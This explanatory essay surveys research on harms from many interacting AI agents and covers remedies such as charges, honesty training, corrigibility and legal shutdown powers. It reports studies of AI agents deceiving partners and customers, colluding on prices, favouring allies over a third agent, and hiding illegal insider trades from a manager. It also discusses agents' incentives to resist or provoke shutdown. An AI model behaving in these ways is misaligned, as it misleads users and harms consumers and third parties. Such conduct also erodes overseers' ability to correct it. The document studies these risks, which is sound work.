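Some externalities build up over time, as when people overfish a lake. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents would preserve a resource they would need again. In each run, four copies of one model managed the electricity of four members of an energy community. Each had to cover 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of demand every night and had 7.25 kWh left over from the day, which it could store in its own battery or give to a shared reserve. Together they were 11 kWh short each night.

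They could take this from the reserve, switch off some of their demand, or use expensive grid electricity. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full. It refilled fastest at about that level and not at all when empty. The researchers changed only how fast it refilled.

Each agent's instructions were to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasted. The instructions included a warning that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no request to preserve it. The agents could not communicate, see what the others had taken, or know that the run would last 24 rounds.

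There were 180 runs. The table shows how far the reserve was, on average, below the level at which it refilled fastest:

| Most the reserve could refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents preserved the reserve as long as it refilled fast enough to meet their needs. During the first 12 rounds of the scarcest condition, they requested on average 21% more than the reserve could replace, and in 29 of 30 runs it was empty or nearly empty at some point. This raised their costs later, with over 93% of the expensive grid electricity they used coming in the second half of the run.

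They could have avoided this by using slightly less electricity. The nightly shortage at the start was less than 2 kWh for the whole group, so each agent needed to switch off only about half a kilowatt-hour of the 3 kWh of demand it was free to switch off. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what a planner would do to get the best service for the whole group, and the planner preserved the reserve in every condition in the table.

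Four users who each cared only about their own supply also kept the reserve at a sustainable level when they valued each round 5% less than the one before. When they cared less about the future, valuing each successive round 10% less, they drained the reserve about as badly as the AI agents did. The calculation is approximate and considers only users who stick to fixed policies, but it suggests that selfishness alone was not enough to cause the depletion.

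This makes the experiment different from the ten-firm example, in which each AI gives its firm the better of two results and a more capable system would make the same choice. The energy agents failed even by their own instructions, since they left themselves short of electricity later. They may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled, or failed to coordinate; the experiment does not show which. Letting the models reason for longer reduced Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but did not significantly help the other two. Better direct alignment or greater ability might therefore be enough to preserve such a reserve, without a charge or a contract.

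### Where the remedies fall short

A charge works only if somebody knows roughly how much harm an action does. If a regulator estimated the harm to other firms at 7 instead of 18, each firm would still gain 1 by dropping its check-ins, and all ten would do so. Harm can be hard to estimate, since an unstable market may look healthy until a crisis, and the harm from political polarisation has no obvious monetary value. The regulator must also be able to detect the action it charges for, which would be difficult because a firm could formally keep its check-ins while its directors approved everything within a minute.

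Korinek and Balwit propose impact assessments for AI systems, modelled on those governments require before a motorway or pipeline is built. These could reveal harms that operators do not know about or would rather not look for. For some harms no charge is high enough, and Krier accepts that the state must forbid actions that could cause a catastrophe, such as making a deadly pathogen.

Even when a harm is well measured, the firms causing it may not all be under one government's control. Suppose two of the ten firms are in each of five countries. When one firm drops its check-ins, its country's firms gain 10 and lose only 4, so a government that cares only about them will allow it. If one country imposed the charge of 18 alone, its two firms would keep their check-ins and end up with −16 each instead of −10. The governments would face the same dilemma as the firms, and a treaty between them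 could fail because some preferred to stay out. Agreement on a goal does not create an authority that can charge firms everywhere, even for the few goals, such as avoiding human extinction, that Korinek and Balwit think nearly everyone in the world shares.

Finally, correcting an externality does not ensure that people have enough to live on. Suppose, in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, that a worker costs 100, AI costs 30, and each layoff costs ten firms a combined 35 in lost sales. A firm then pays a charge of 31.5 per layoff for the harm to the other nine. If automation has no other costs, the firm still gains 35 from each task it automates. All ten firms will automate everything, which is best for their owners, but each worker loses 70 in pay. The state could raise the charge to reflect the workers' losses, but this would help those who still lost their jobs only if the state gave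 them the money.

Bargaining can also favour those who already have the most. Krier notes that a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because the farmer needs cash, rather than because the pollution does little harm. If AI made human labour redundant, many more people might be in the farmer's position, with little to offer and little influence over what others did. Krier suggests giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power, and equal votes on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. Korinek and Balwit likewise argue that society would need new norms for giving people an income.

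## Deception and collusion without intent

Charges and contracts can correct a market only if people know what is happening in it. Deception and collusion make this harder, because buyers may believe false things about a product or pay prices that rival sellers are keeping high. Both words usually imply an intent to do wrong, yet AI systems could produce false beliefs and high prices without meaning to mislead anyone or agreeing on anything.

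### Two definitions of deception

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing somebody to believe something false. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) explains why many philosophers find this too broad. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. These philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him. On the traditional, stricter definition, a deceiver causes a false belief intentionally, and knows or believes that it is false.

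Deceiving someone doesn't require a lie. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. Mary had a date with him the night before, but she answers, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks, which suggests that she hasn't.

The strict definition of deception applies only to something that has beliefs and intentions. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines both by behaviour, so that researchers can test AI systems for them. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome gives it enough reason to choose its policy over another. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely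 believes the proposition, and S does not believe it.

In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) define deception without reference to intention, using a functional definition from research on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a mistaken belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model makes something up but gains nothing from anyone's reaction.

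However, the formal version of their definition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, so the sender must still have a belief. The sender must also have interests, or nothing could benefit it. A broader functional definition drops the comparison and counts a false belief as the product of deception if it arises because it leads to success. This requires only a process that keeps whatever succeeds, such as training, or customers choosing between sellers.

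### When a group lies

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey extends the strict approach to groups. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, sets out her definition: a group lies to someone if it states something to them, believes the statement is false, and intends to be deceptive about it. This covers only groups that can believe and intend things, which again raises the question of whether groups can be agents. A group that cannot believe or assert anything cannot be responsible for lying, as Hyska (2023) notes in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*.

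Some philosophers hold that a group believes whatever its members openly agree to treat as its view. Lackey rejects this in *Group belief*, a post for Oxford University Press. In her slightly fictionalised example, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe that smoking causes cancer, but they agree that the company's official position will be that it does not. If agreement were enough for belief, the company would believe this position, and its advertisements stating it could not be lies. Lackey argues instead that a group believes something only if a significant share of the members with authority over the matter believe it, and their reasons fit together reasonably well.

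A group's statements can differ more from what its members think. In *on testimony*, an interview with 3:AM, Lackey described a group whose members each enter data into a system, and whose spokesperson then announces a result that none of them could have stated.

The definition is hardest to apply when a group disagrees internally and its spokesperson is sincere. In 2019 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said climate change was not the top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had reported otherwise for years. Hormio argues that a statement can be a group lie even if the speaker believes it. To identify such lies, Hormio proposes two requirements for an honest statement by an organisation with expertise. The statement must not conflict with what the organisation or its relevant parts know, unless there is a coherent reason for the change, and the organisation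 must have reached its position in good faith.

The first requirement would be useful for teams of AI agents. Suppose one agent's tests show that a battery overheats, and another agent that hasn't seen the tests writes that the battery is safe. Neither agent lies, but an auditor could find the conflict in the team's records without first deciding what the team intended.

### A drone that misreports its map

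Sometimes only one member of a group is deceptive. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated two drones, run by language models, that explored a grid together. Each square was worth between −1 and 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sent several squares to the first drone, which alone could see the map. That drone passed the squares and their values on to the second, which chose one to explore. The first drone then chose from those left. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

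In the first round of one run, the first drone reported a square worth 2 as worth 0, and a square worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone took the square worth 1, leaving the square worth 2 for the first drone. The team scored 3 points, as it would have if the drones had swapped squares, so the false reports did not change the team's total but gave the first drone an extra point.

Over eight runs of four rounds, 72 of the first drone's 128 reports were false, with at least six in every run. Most swapped a 1 for a 2 or the reverse. Huang and colleagues infer from this pattern that the drone was trading off its own gain against the team's. But some reports are harder to explain this way. In one round, the drone gave a hazardous square a value of 1, which could have lost the team points if its partner had gone there. Researchers could test for intention by giving the second drone its own map. If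 the first drone then stopped misreporting, it had probably been doing so because of the effect on its partner.

If the drone did intend this effect, it deceived its partner under both definitions. We don't need to ask whether the team is an agent, because one member deceived another. The harm also isn't structural by Google DeepMind's test, since correcting the first drone would prevent it.

### Sales pitches that compete for customers

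Companies can train a language model on whichever of its advertisements customers prefer. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products sold on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, all played by another language model, each commented on both pitches and chose one. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the pitch most customers preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict their comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

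El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 other products, and used GPT-4o to check for claims that the product descriptions did not support. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different methods of training Llama. With the simpler method, the trained model won 56.3% of the contests, 6.3 points more than an even split, and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. With text feedback, it won 55.9%, and misrepresentation rose by 14.0%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%.

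That is about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. The increase is also smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the original model, which ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%. So the best-known figure is weak evidence by itself. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated customers defined by facts such as age and income instead of short biographies. These are the results for text feedback:

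| Model | Simulated customers | Contests won after training | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Biographies | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | 57.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen | Biographies | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen | Demographic profiles | 57.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The rise in Llama's misrepresentation rate from 2.4% to 3.6% is the clearest sign that competition can favour falsehood. But the largest gain in sales, which Qwen made with demographic profiles, came with almost no extra misrepresentation, so a model can learn to sell better without misleading more people. With biographies, Qwen misrepresented more products but its sales hardly rose.

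Results in other markets also varied. When Qwen learned to write social media posts that simulated users preferred, the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The gains in sales seem to be real, at least for Llama. When El and Zou asked people which product description would make them more likely to buy, people chose the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

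One trained model praised a watch case for its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention a material. Under the strict definition, this was an attempt to deceive only if the model intended buyers to believe something it did not believe. El and Zou did not test for that, and the model may have had no belief about the material, which would also make Chen and colleagues' formal definition hard to apply.

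On the broader functional definition, such claims are deceptive if training favoured them because customers believed them. Researchers could test this by retraining the model with customers who can look up the material. If the model stopped inventing materials, training had favoured the claims for that reason, whereas if it continued, they were probably a side effect of training, closer to hallucination.

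AI agents can also adapt to competition without retraining. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts, reviewed a session afterwards and rewrote their own strategies. An AI client chose the winner based on what the bidders told it, while an AI auditor compared their claims with their true abilities. In a version that permitted deception, a larger Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after one revision, and the model made more false claims. Deceptive strategies also carried over to new kinds of contract better than honest ones did, which may be one reason competition favours them.

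However, at least 80% of sessions contained a false claim before any agent had revised its strategy, even when the instructions did not mention deception, so competition strengthened a tendency the agents already had. Ying and colleagues also define deception as intentional but measure it by counting false claims, so their results support the functional definition better than the strict one.

In a market like this, correcting one seller's model may achieve little if customers move to a competitor whose pitches are more persuasive. The harm then comes from the structure of the market, even though each misleading pitch has an identifiable source.

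### Twenty honest tests of a useless product

A group can also create a false belief without anyone making a false statement. Suppose twenty AI agents independently test a product that does nothing. They use the common 5% significance level, at which a useless product has a 5% chance of passing by luck. An agent whose test succeeds publishes the result truthfully. The others publish nothing, because nobody asked for reports of failures. The chance that all twenty tests fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one agent publishes a positive result.

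Readers go wrong because they don't know about the failures. Suppose a reader initially gives the product an even chance of working, and a test of a working product succeeds 80% of the time. If the reader assumes that the published test was the only one, the probability that the product works becomes

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 94%.

If the reader knows that there were twenty tests, and learns only that at least one succeeded, the probability is

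1 / (1 + 0.64) ≈ 61%,

because at least one of twenty tests of a working product would almost certainly succeed. Someone who saw one success and nineteen failures would be practically certain that the product was useless.

None of the agents deceives anyone in the strict sense. The publishing agent believes what it writes, and the others don't intend to hide anything. Chen and colleagues' formal definition doesn't apply either, because the reader and the publishing agent share the same mistaken belief.

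Under the broader functional definition, whether this counts as deception depends on why the failures go unpublished. It counts if the manufacturer keeps hiring agents that report only successes because their reports sell the product, since the false belief then arises because it makes the manufacturer money. It doesn't count if failures go unpublished merely because they are dull.

If the manufacturer had ordered twenty tests so that it could advertise a lucky one, it would be deceiving people even in the strict sense, since it would be misleading them with a true statement, as Mary does. How the agents are organised also matters. If all twenty work for one laboratory, that laboratory has nineteen results that conflict with its announcement, so the announcement fails Hormio's first requirement. If they work for twenty laboratories that do not share their records, no organisation has the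 conflicting evidence, and no group could be lying.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

Collusion can also occur with or without intent. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 a day when both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €180 that day. The other then lowers its price as well, and from the next day on each earns €20. Let γ be the value a station places on tomorrow's profit relative to the same profit today. Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting if

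100 / (1 − γ) ≥ 180 + 20γ / (1 − γ),

which is true whenever γ is 0.5 or more. The stations therefore need to care only half as much about tomorrow as about today to keep prices high, even if they have never been in contact.

This is tacit collusion, which Huang and colleagues define by two conditions. The sellers together earn more than they would under competition, and no seller can gain by deviating alone, because of how the others would respond. Neither condition requires an agreement or an intention.

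Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple algorithms can learn to collude by trial and error. In their simulated market, each algorithm set a price, observed its profit, and gradually learned which price was most profitable given recent prices. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. Prices generally settled above the competitive level but below the monopoly level.

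The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price. Its competitor cut its own price in response, and both gradually returned to high prices. This response is the experiment's best evidence of collusion, because algorithms that had merely failed to learn to compete would not be expected to punish a price cut. Margins rose at German petrol stations after they adopted pricing algorithms, which is consistent with the same mechanism, but margins alone do not show how the algorithms respond to one another.

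Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed a very large number of rounds to learn. Language models have already been trained on text about pricing and may need far fewer. Huang and colleagues had three AI sellers offer identical goods over ten rounds. The goods cost each seller 10 to supply. The cheapest seller won each sale, and tied sellers split the profit. Competition should have pushed prices close to 10. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices tended to rise or stayed at 15 or more.

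One of five runs was collusive with basic instructions, none of five when the instructions also encouraged the sellers to value long-term returns, and three of five when they added a patient, reward-seeking personality. Five runs per condition are too few to show that the instructions caused the difference. The sellers could also send one another public messages, so the experiment did not isolate collusion without communication. The second part of the researchers' definition of collusion is that sellers punish those that undercut them, but the researchers looked only at prices.

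AI agents can also help each other in ways that harm a third. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, agents A, B and C queued for a computer. They had 30 hours of work between them, but only 20 hours were available at a low price. After finishing a stage of its work, an agent could move another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A did this for C, in some cases describing C as an ally, and C often did the same for A. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to finish their work while B could not afford to. When it cost $80, A and C tended to stop after each had helped the other once.

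Prices can stay high even without learning or favours. Suppose every shop uses software that immediately matches any lower price. A discount then attracts almost no extra customers, so each shop has little reason to offer one. The matching rule appears to benefit shoppers, and each shop may have adopted it for that reason.

### Why competition law struggles

US law bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law bans agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Investigators therefore look for evidence of contact between competitors, such as emails or meetings. Similar high prices are generally not enough to prove a violation, because firms with the same costs often charge similar prices, and a court can hardly order a seller to ignore what its competitors charge.

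This approach does not address tacit collusion, which mattered less when it was hard to sustain. People can be slow to notice a competitor's discount, and the more sellers there are, the more likely it is that one will undercut the rest. Software can watch every competitor's price and respond within seconds, which removes much of the gain from undercutting. Investigators have an agreement to find if managers agree to fix prices and use software to do it, but there may be no agreement if each firm buys its software in good faith and the algorithms learn to keep prices high.

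US consumer law treats deception differently, because a company can break the ban on deceptive sales practices without intending to mislead anyone. El and Zou based their check for misrepresentation on this ban, which is in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Lawmakers could similarly ban high prices whatever their cause, but this would be harder to enforce, because a regulator can check a claim about silicone against the watch case, whereas to judge a price it would have to know what the price would have been under competition.

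An investigator can rerun an algorithm under controlled conditions, which isn't possible with a human manager. The investigator could hold the other petrol station's price fixed and calculate which price would earn the most. In the example, undercutting would bring in €180 instead of €100. If a station's algorithm still charges the high price, it either has not learned to compete or is allowing for its competitor's response. Simulating a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would help distinguish between these explanations. The method requires good estimates of demand, and a language model might behave differently if it recognised the test.

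### What honesty training and individual checks can catch

Honesty training works best against statements an agent does not believe. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems a simulated portfolio to manage and inside information about a merger. They compared single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third decided and reported to a manager. Across seven language models, teams traded on the information in 68.2% of runs and single agents in 35.4%. Teams hid the reason for the trade and kept hiding it when the manager asked in 62.2% of runs, and single agents did so in 31.0%.

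Most of this difference comes from how often teams and single agents traded illegally. Among runs with an illegal trade, about 91% of teams and 88% of single agents kept up the deception. Training on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, cut the teams' illegal trades to 37% of runs and their persistent deception to 30%. About 81% of the teams that traded illegally after this training still hid why. The training apparently made agents much less likely to trade illegally, but only somewhat more likely to admit it when they did.

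Similar training might help with the drone. It offers less protection when companies compete for customers, because a company may later train an honest model for sales or replace it with one that sells more. El and Zou's models misrepresented products despite instructions to be truthful. The training would change nothing for the twenty testers, who are already honest. Honesty might help sellers collude, because they could trust one another's announcements that they will keep prices high.

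Checks on individual models work when there is something to compare their statements with. A coordinator with the map could catch the drone's false reports, and GPT-4o could catch an invented material by reading the product description. People who reviewed 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts on sales pitches agreed with 18. But a company may prefer not to run a check that reduces its sales. El and Zou found that OpenAI's training service rejected a job involving election content, but they met no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

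Checking each of the twenty testers individually would miss the problem, because every published report is accurate. Somebody has to count the tests, for instance by requiring agents to register each test before running it. If readers know there were twenty, they can require a significance level of 0.25% instead of 5%, which reduces the chance of at least one false success from 64% to about 5%.

A pricing algorithm may likewise pass a test against competitors that never respond, then keep prices high against ones that do. Huang and colleagues report that agents may continue to collude despite warnings if nothing in the market enforces them, so people can't rely on instructions alone. The $80 charge in the queue, by contrast, made repeated favours less worthwhile, whether or not the agents meant to shut anyone out.

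## Corrigibility when there is no single system to stop

If honest agents can spread false beliefs and pricing algorithms can keep prices high without any agreement, people may prefer to intervene directly. Corrigibility seems well suited to direct intervention because it does not depend on what anyone intended. A regulator could switch off a pricing algorithm without first deciding whether it had colluded. But the regulator would need to know what to switch off and what would happen as a result.

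### Conditions for a single system

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the concept because an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction. It will usually achieve less of its goal if people turn it off or give it a different one. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum conditions:

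- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself. If it creates other agents, they must be corrigible too.

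Even a simple shutdown button can give an agent a reason to influence whether people press it. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing its work, or 5 for shutting down after someone presses the button. It then gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15 points instead, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

One remedy is to adjust the reward for shutting down so that the agent always expects the same reward whether or not it is shut down. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent would not make even the smallest sacrifice to keep the machines it builds under control. For example, if it wrote software for machinery on a building site, it would not spend even a moment making the machinery respond to the shutdown button. Pressing the button could then stop the agent but leave its machines running.

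*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) considers a narrower task. The agent must shut down on request in specified circumstances, must not try to prevent such requests, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad allows the agent to encourage requests, since it may be good for an agent to ask people to stop it before it causes a catastrophe. An agent that cares about people's wishes should also take an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would do harm. Thorstad therefore doubts that existing arguments show how hard it would be to shut down an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe.

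Even if developers solved this problem for every agent, their solution would still depend on a bounded system, a recognised overseer and a safe state for the system to end up in. Soares and colleagues refer to "the programmers", and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) refers to a human overseer whose instructions the agent follows. Neither definition covers what an agent should do if several people give it conflicting orders.

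Soares and colleagues acknowledge that a safe state is hard to define. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, letting go of all its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down could require parts of the agent to keep running for days. Carey and Everitt therefore also require that shutdown cause no harm, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes.

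### The off-switch game

An AI system might accept correction because it expects people to know something it does not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

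Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, and let switching off be worth 0. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E is the average over what the robot thinks *U* might be. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

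For example, suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the human will allow the action only if it is good. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone.

But people make mistakes. If the human chooses correctly a fraction *p* of the time, waiting is worth 10*p* − 4, which is more than 2 only if *p* is above 0.6. The robot should defer only if the human is more reliable than the robot's best guess. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

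A robot that is certain what the human wants will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human is not fully rational. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain will ask too often to be of much use.

The result also requires a robot that is already trying to serve the human, which is much of what alignment researchers hope to achieve. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects that a shutdown button is a last resort, so it should work even if the designers have made mistakes about the robot's goals or beliefs.

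Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in passing that the two players could, at the extreme, represent the human race and all AI systems. The game would then require humanity to have something like one set of preferences and to act on them as one person would, and it would require the AI systems to have a single off switch. Structural harms arise largely because these conditions do not hold.

### Two robots and one supervisor

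Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extend the game to two AI agents. Each can choose action α, choose action β, or let a human choose between them. They define a game as corrigible if it has exactly one equilibrium, in which both agents let the human choose.

In one of their examples, two industrial robots must each process resource α or resource β. Both want the best result for the human, but they do not know which of two situations they are in:

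| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Value in situation 1 | Value in situation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | α | 3 | 3 |
| α | β | 4 | 1 |
| β | α | 1 | 4 |
| β | β | 2 | 2 |

Suppose both robots consider the situations equally likely, and the supervisor knows which one they are in. If both ask and the supervisor chooses correctly, the result is worth 4. If one robot chooses for itself while the other asks, the best it can expect is 3.5, so both will ask. If the supervisor sometimes picks the worst option, both robots will still ask as long as they believe it chooses correctly more than two-thirds of the time.

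In this example, each robot has a best action in each situation, whatever the other does. Dable-Heath and colleagues also consider games more like rock-paper-scissors, in which each agent's best action depends on the other's. When the agents were unsure which kind of game they were playing, both would still ask the supervisor for a range of beliefs. But for some other beliefs, an agent became less willing to ask as the supervisor became more rational.

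In a further version, one agent defends a computer network against another. The defender consults its human supervisor when it is unsure which action is better and believes the supervisor is rational and on its side. It gains nothing by asking a supervisor who answers at random. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect defenders to be less corrigible when there are more adversaries or more possible actions, because they will then learn less from the supervisor's answer.

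In the ten-firm example, each AI has a different supervisor. If each AI asks its firm's directors whether to drop the check-ins, the directors will all say yes. All ten AIs will then have deferred to rational humans, and each firm will still end up with −10.

Even with one agent and one human, corrigibility does not guarantee a good result. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and do more harm than good, or do good while violating them. Nayebi's design guarantees a benefit on average, but partly because it assumes an overseer who stops the agent whenever stopping is the better choice. Each of the ten boards meets this standard for its own firm, but none has a reason to apply it to the market as a whole.

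### Stopping one firm out of ten

Suppose instead that a regulator can order any of the ten AI systems to stop, and that each obeys immediately. All ten firms have dropped their check-ins. The regulator stops one firm's AI, and the firm's directors go back to running it with check-ins. That firm falls from −10 to −18, while the others improve from −10 to −8 and have the same incentive as before.

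Even this improvement may not last. Suppose the harm depends on how much business runs without check-ins, rather than on how many firms have dropped them. The stopped firm is slower, so its customers move to its rivals. Once they have all moved, as much business runs without check-ins as before. This obstacle, replacement, is what one would expect from a robust agent-agnostic process.

Replacement can occur even within what looks like one system. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez lists six places where people could halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to other tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Several companies may control them. If the developer stops the model, instructions it has already issued may still take effect. If the user shuts down the agent's server, the program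 can start again elsewhere.

The regulator could prevent replacement by stopping all ten firms at once, but it would then face a second obstacle, which is dependence on the service. Customers would have nowhere else to go, and the firms may have dismissed the people who used to do the work. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. If the agent were halted, the plants would still need days to recover.

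A shutdown can also cause harm directly. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes applied to hold it on their own. After the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its engine, as the railway's instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, which then slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died.

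Stopping one firm achieves little if other firms can easily take over its service, and if they can't, it hurts the people who rely on that service. In the ten-firm example, the regulator could avoid both problems by letting all ten firms keep operating but ordering them to restore their check-ins. The order would have to remain in force because the firms would still have an incentive to drop the check-ins.

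The remaining obstacle is disagreement over who may order a system stopped. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a known way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, but wanted the law to set out a clear process. Anthropic also argued that other public models had comparable abilities. If so, users could have switched to those. Anthropic restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter against the known method.

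Making AI systems more obedient does not settle such disputes. Perez describes an agent that deleted its own files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that obeys too few people is also a problem. If the directors of one of the ten firms told the firm's AI to ignore the regulator, it could help them and still meet all four of Soares and colleagues' conditions, because the conditions mention only the programmers.

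### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have long experience of stopping many independent actors at once. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. It pauses again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The pauses give people time to find out whether the fall has a good reason, and buyers time to come forward.

The rule partly addresses all three obstacles. It covers every US stock exchange, so a seller cannot switch to another one. Investors keep their shares and know roughly when trading will resume, though some may need cash sooner. Everyone also knows in advance what will trigger a halt, so officials do not have to argue about it during a crash.

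The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows why it matters how much of a system a halt covers. US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the worst point, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the main futures contract on the S&P 500 for five seconds, after which the contract's price stopped falling and began to recover. But the pause did not cover the shares themselves, and many kept falling, some to one cent. US regulators then introduced halts that stop trading in an individual share on every exchange at once.

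In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when its main index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. The second time, the index reached the 7% limit within minutes of the halt ending. The authorities then suspended the rule. Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins, which helps trigger it.

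The magnet effect resembles a problem that Soares and colleagues want to avoid in a single agent, an incentive to cause its own shutdown. Traders can trigger a halt by trying to escape it, even if none of them wants one. China's two limits were close together, which probably made this worse.

US markets halted four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and never reached the 13% limit. The halts may have helped, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. On 12 and 16 March, the market closed well below the level at which it had halted. The evidence is mixed. A short pause can interrupt a sudden spiral, especially one driven by fast automated trading, but it can also encourage people to sell earlier.

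Halts are also suited only to harms that depend on speed or panic. If the ten firms stopped for 15 minutes, they would resume with the same incentives.

### The law of stopping AI systems

Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents from a public database to find out how people stop harmful AI in practice. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from decisions by companies, regulators, courts or infrastructure providers.

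In 632 of the cases without a stop, Perez judged that one would have been possible if the necessary technology or legal authority had existed. Authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in 126. For systems that acted with little supervision, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

Two AI models classified the incidents and agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible, and Perez then resolved their disagreements. Perez also chose to count deepfakes and similar content as a gap in legal authority, which raised the total for that category. The database is also a poor guide to structural harm, because problems like slow courts and high prices build up gradually and may never appear as incidents.

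Existing law offers little help. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of these cover systems already in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a safe state, but does not define that state. None of the 40 provides for halting an agent in several places at once. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to shut down a running system, but it has not become law.

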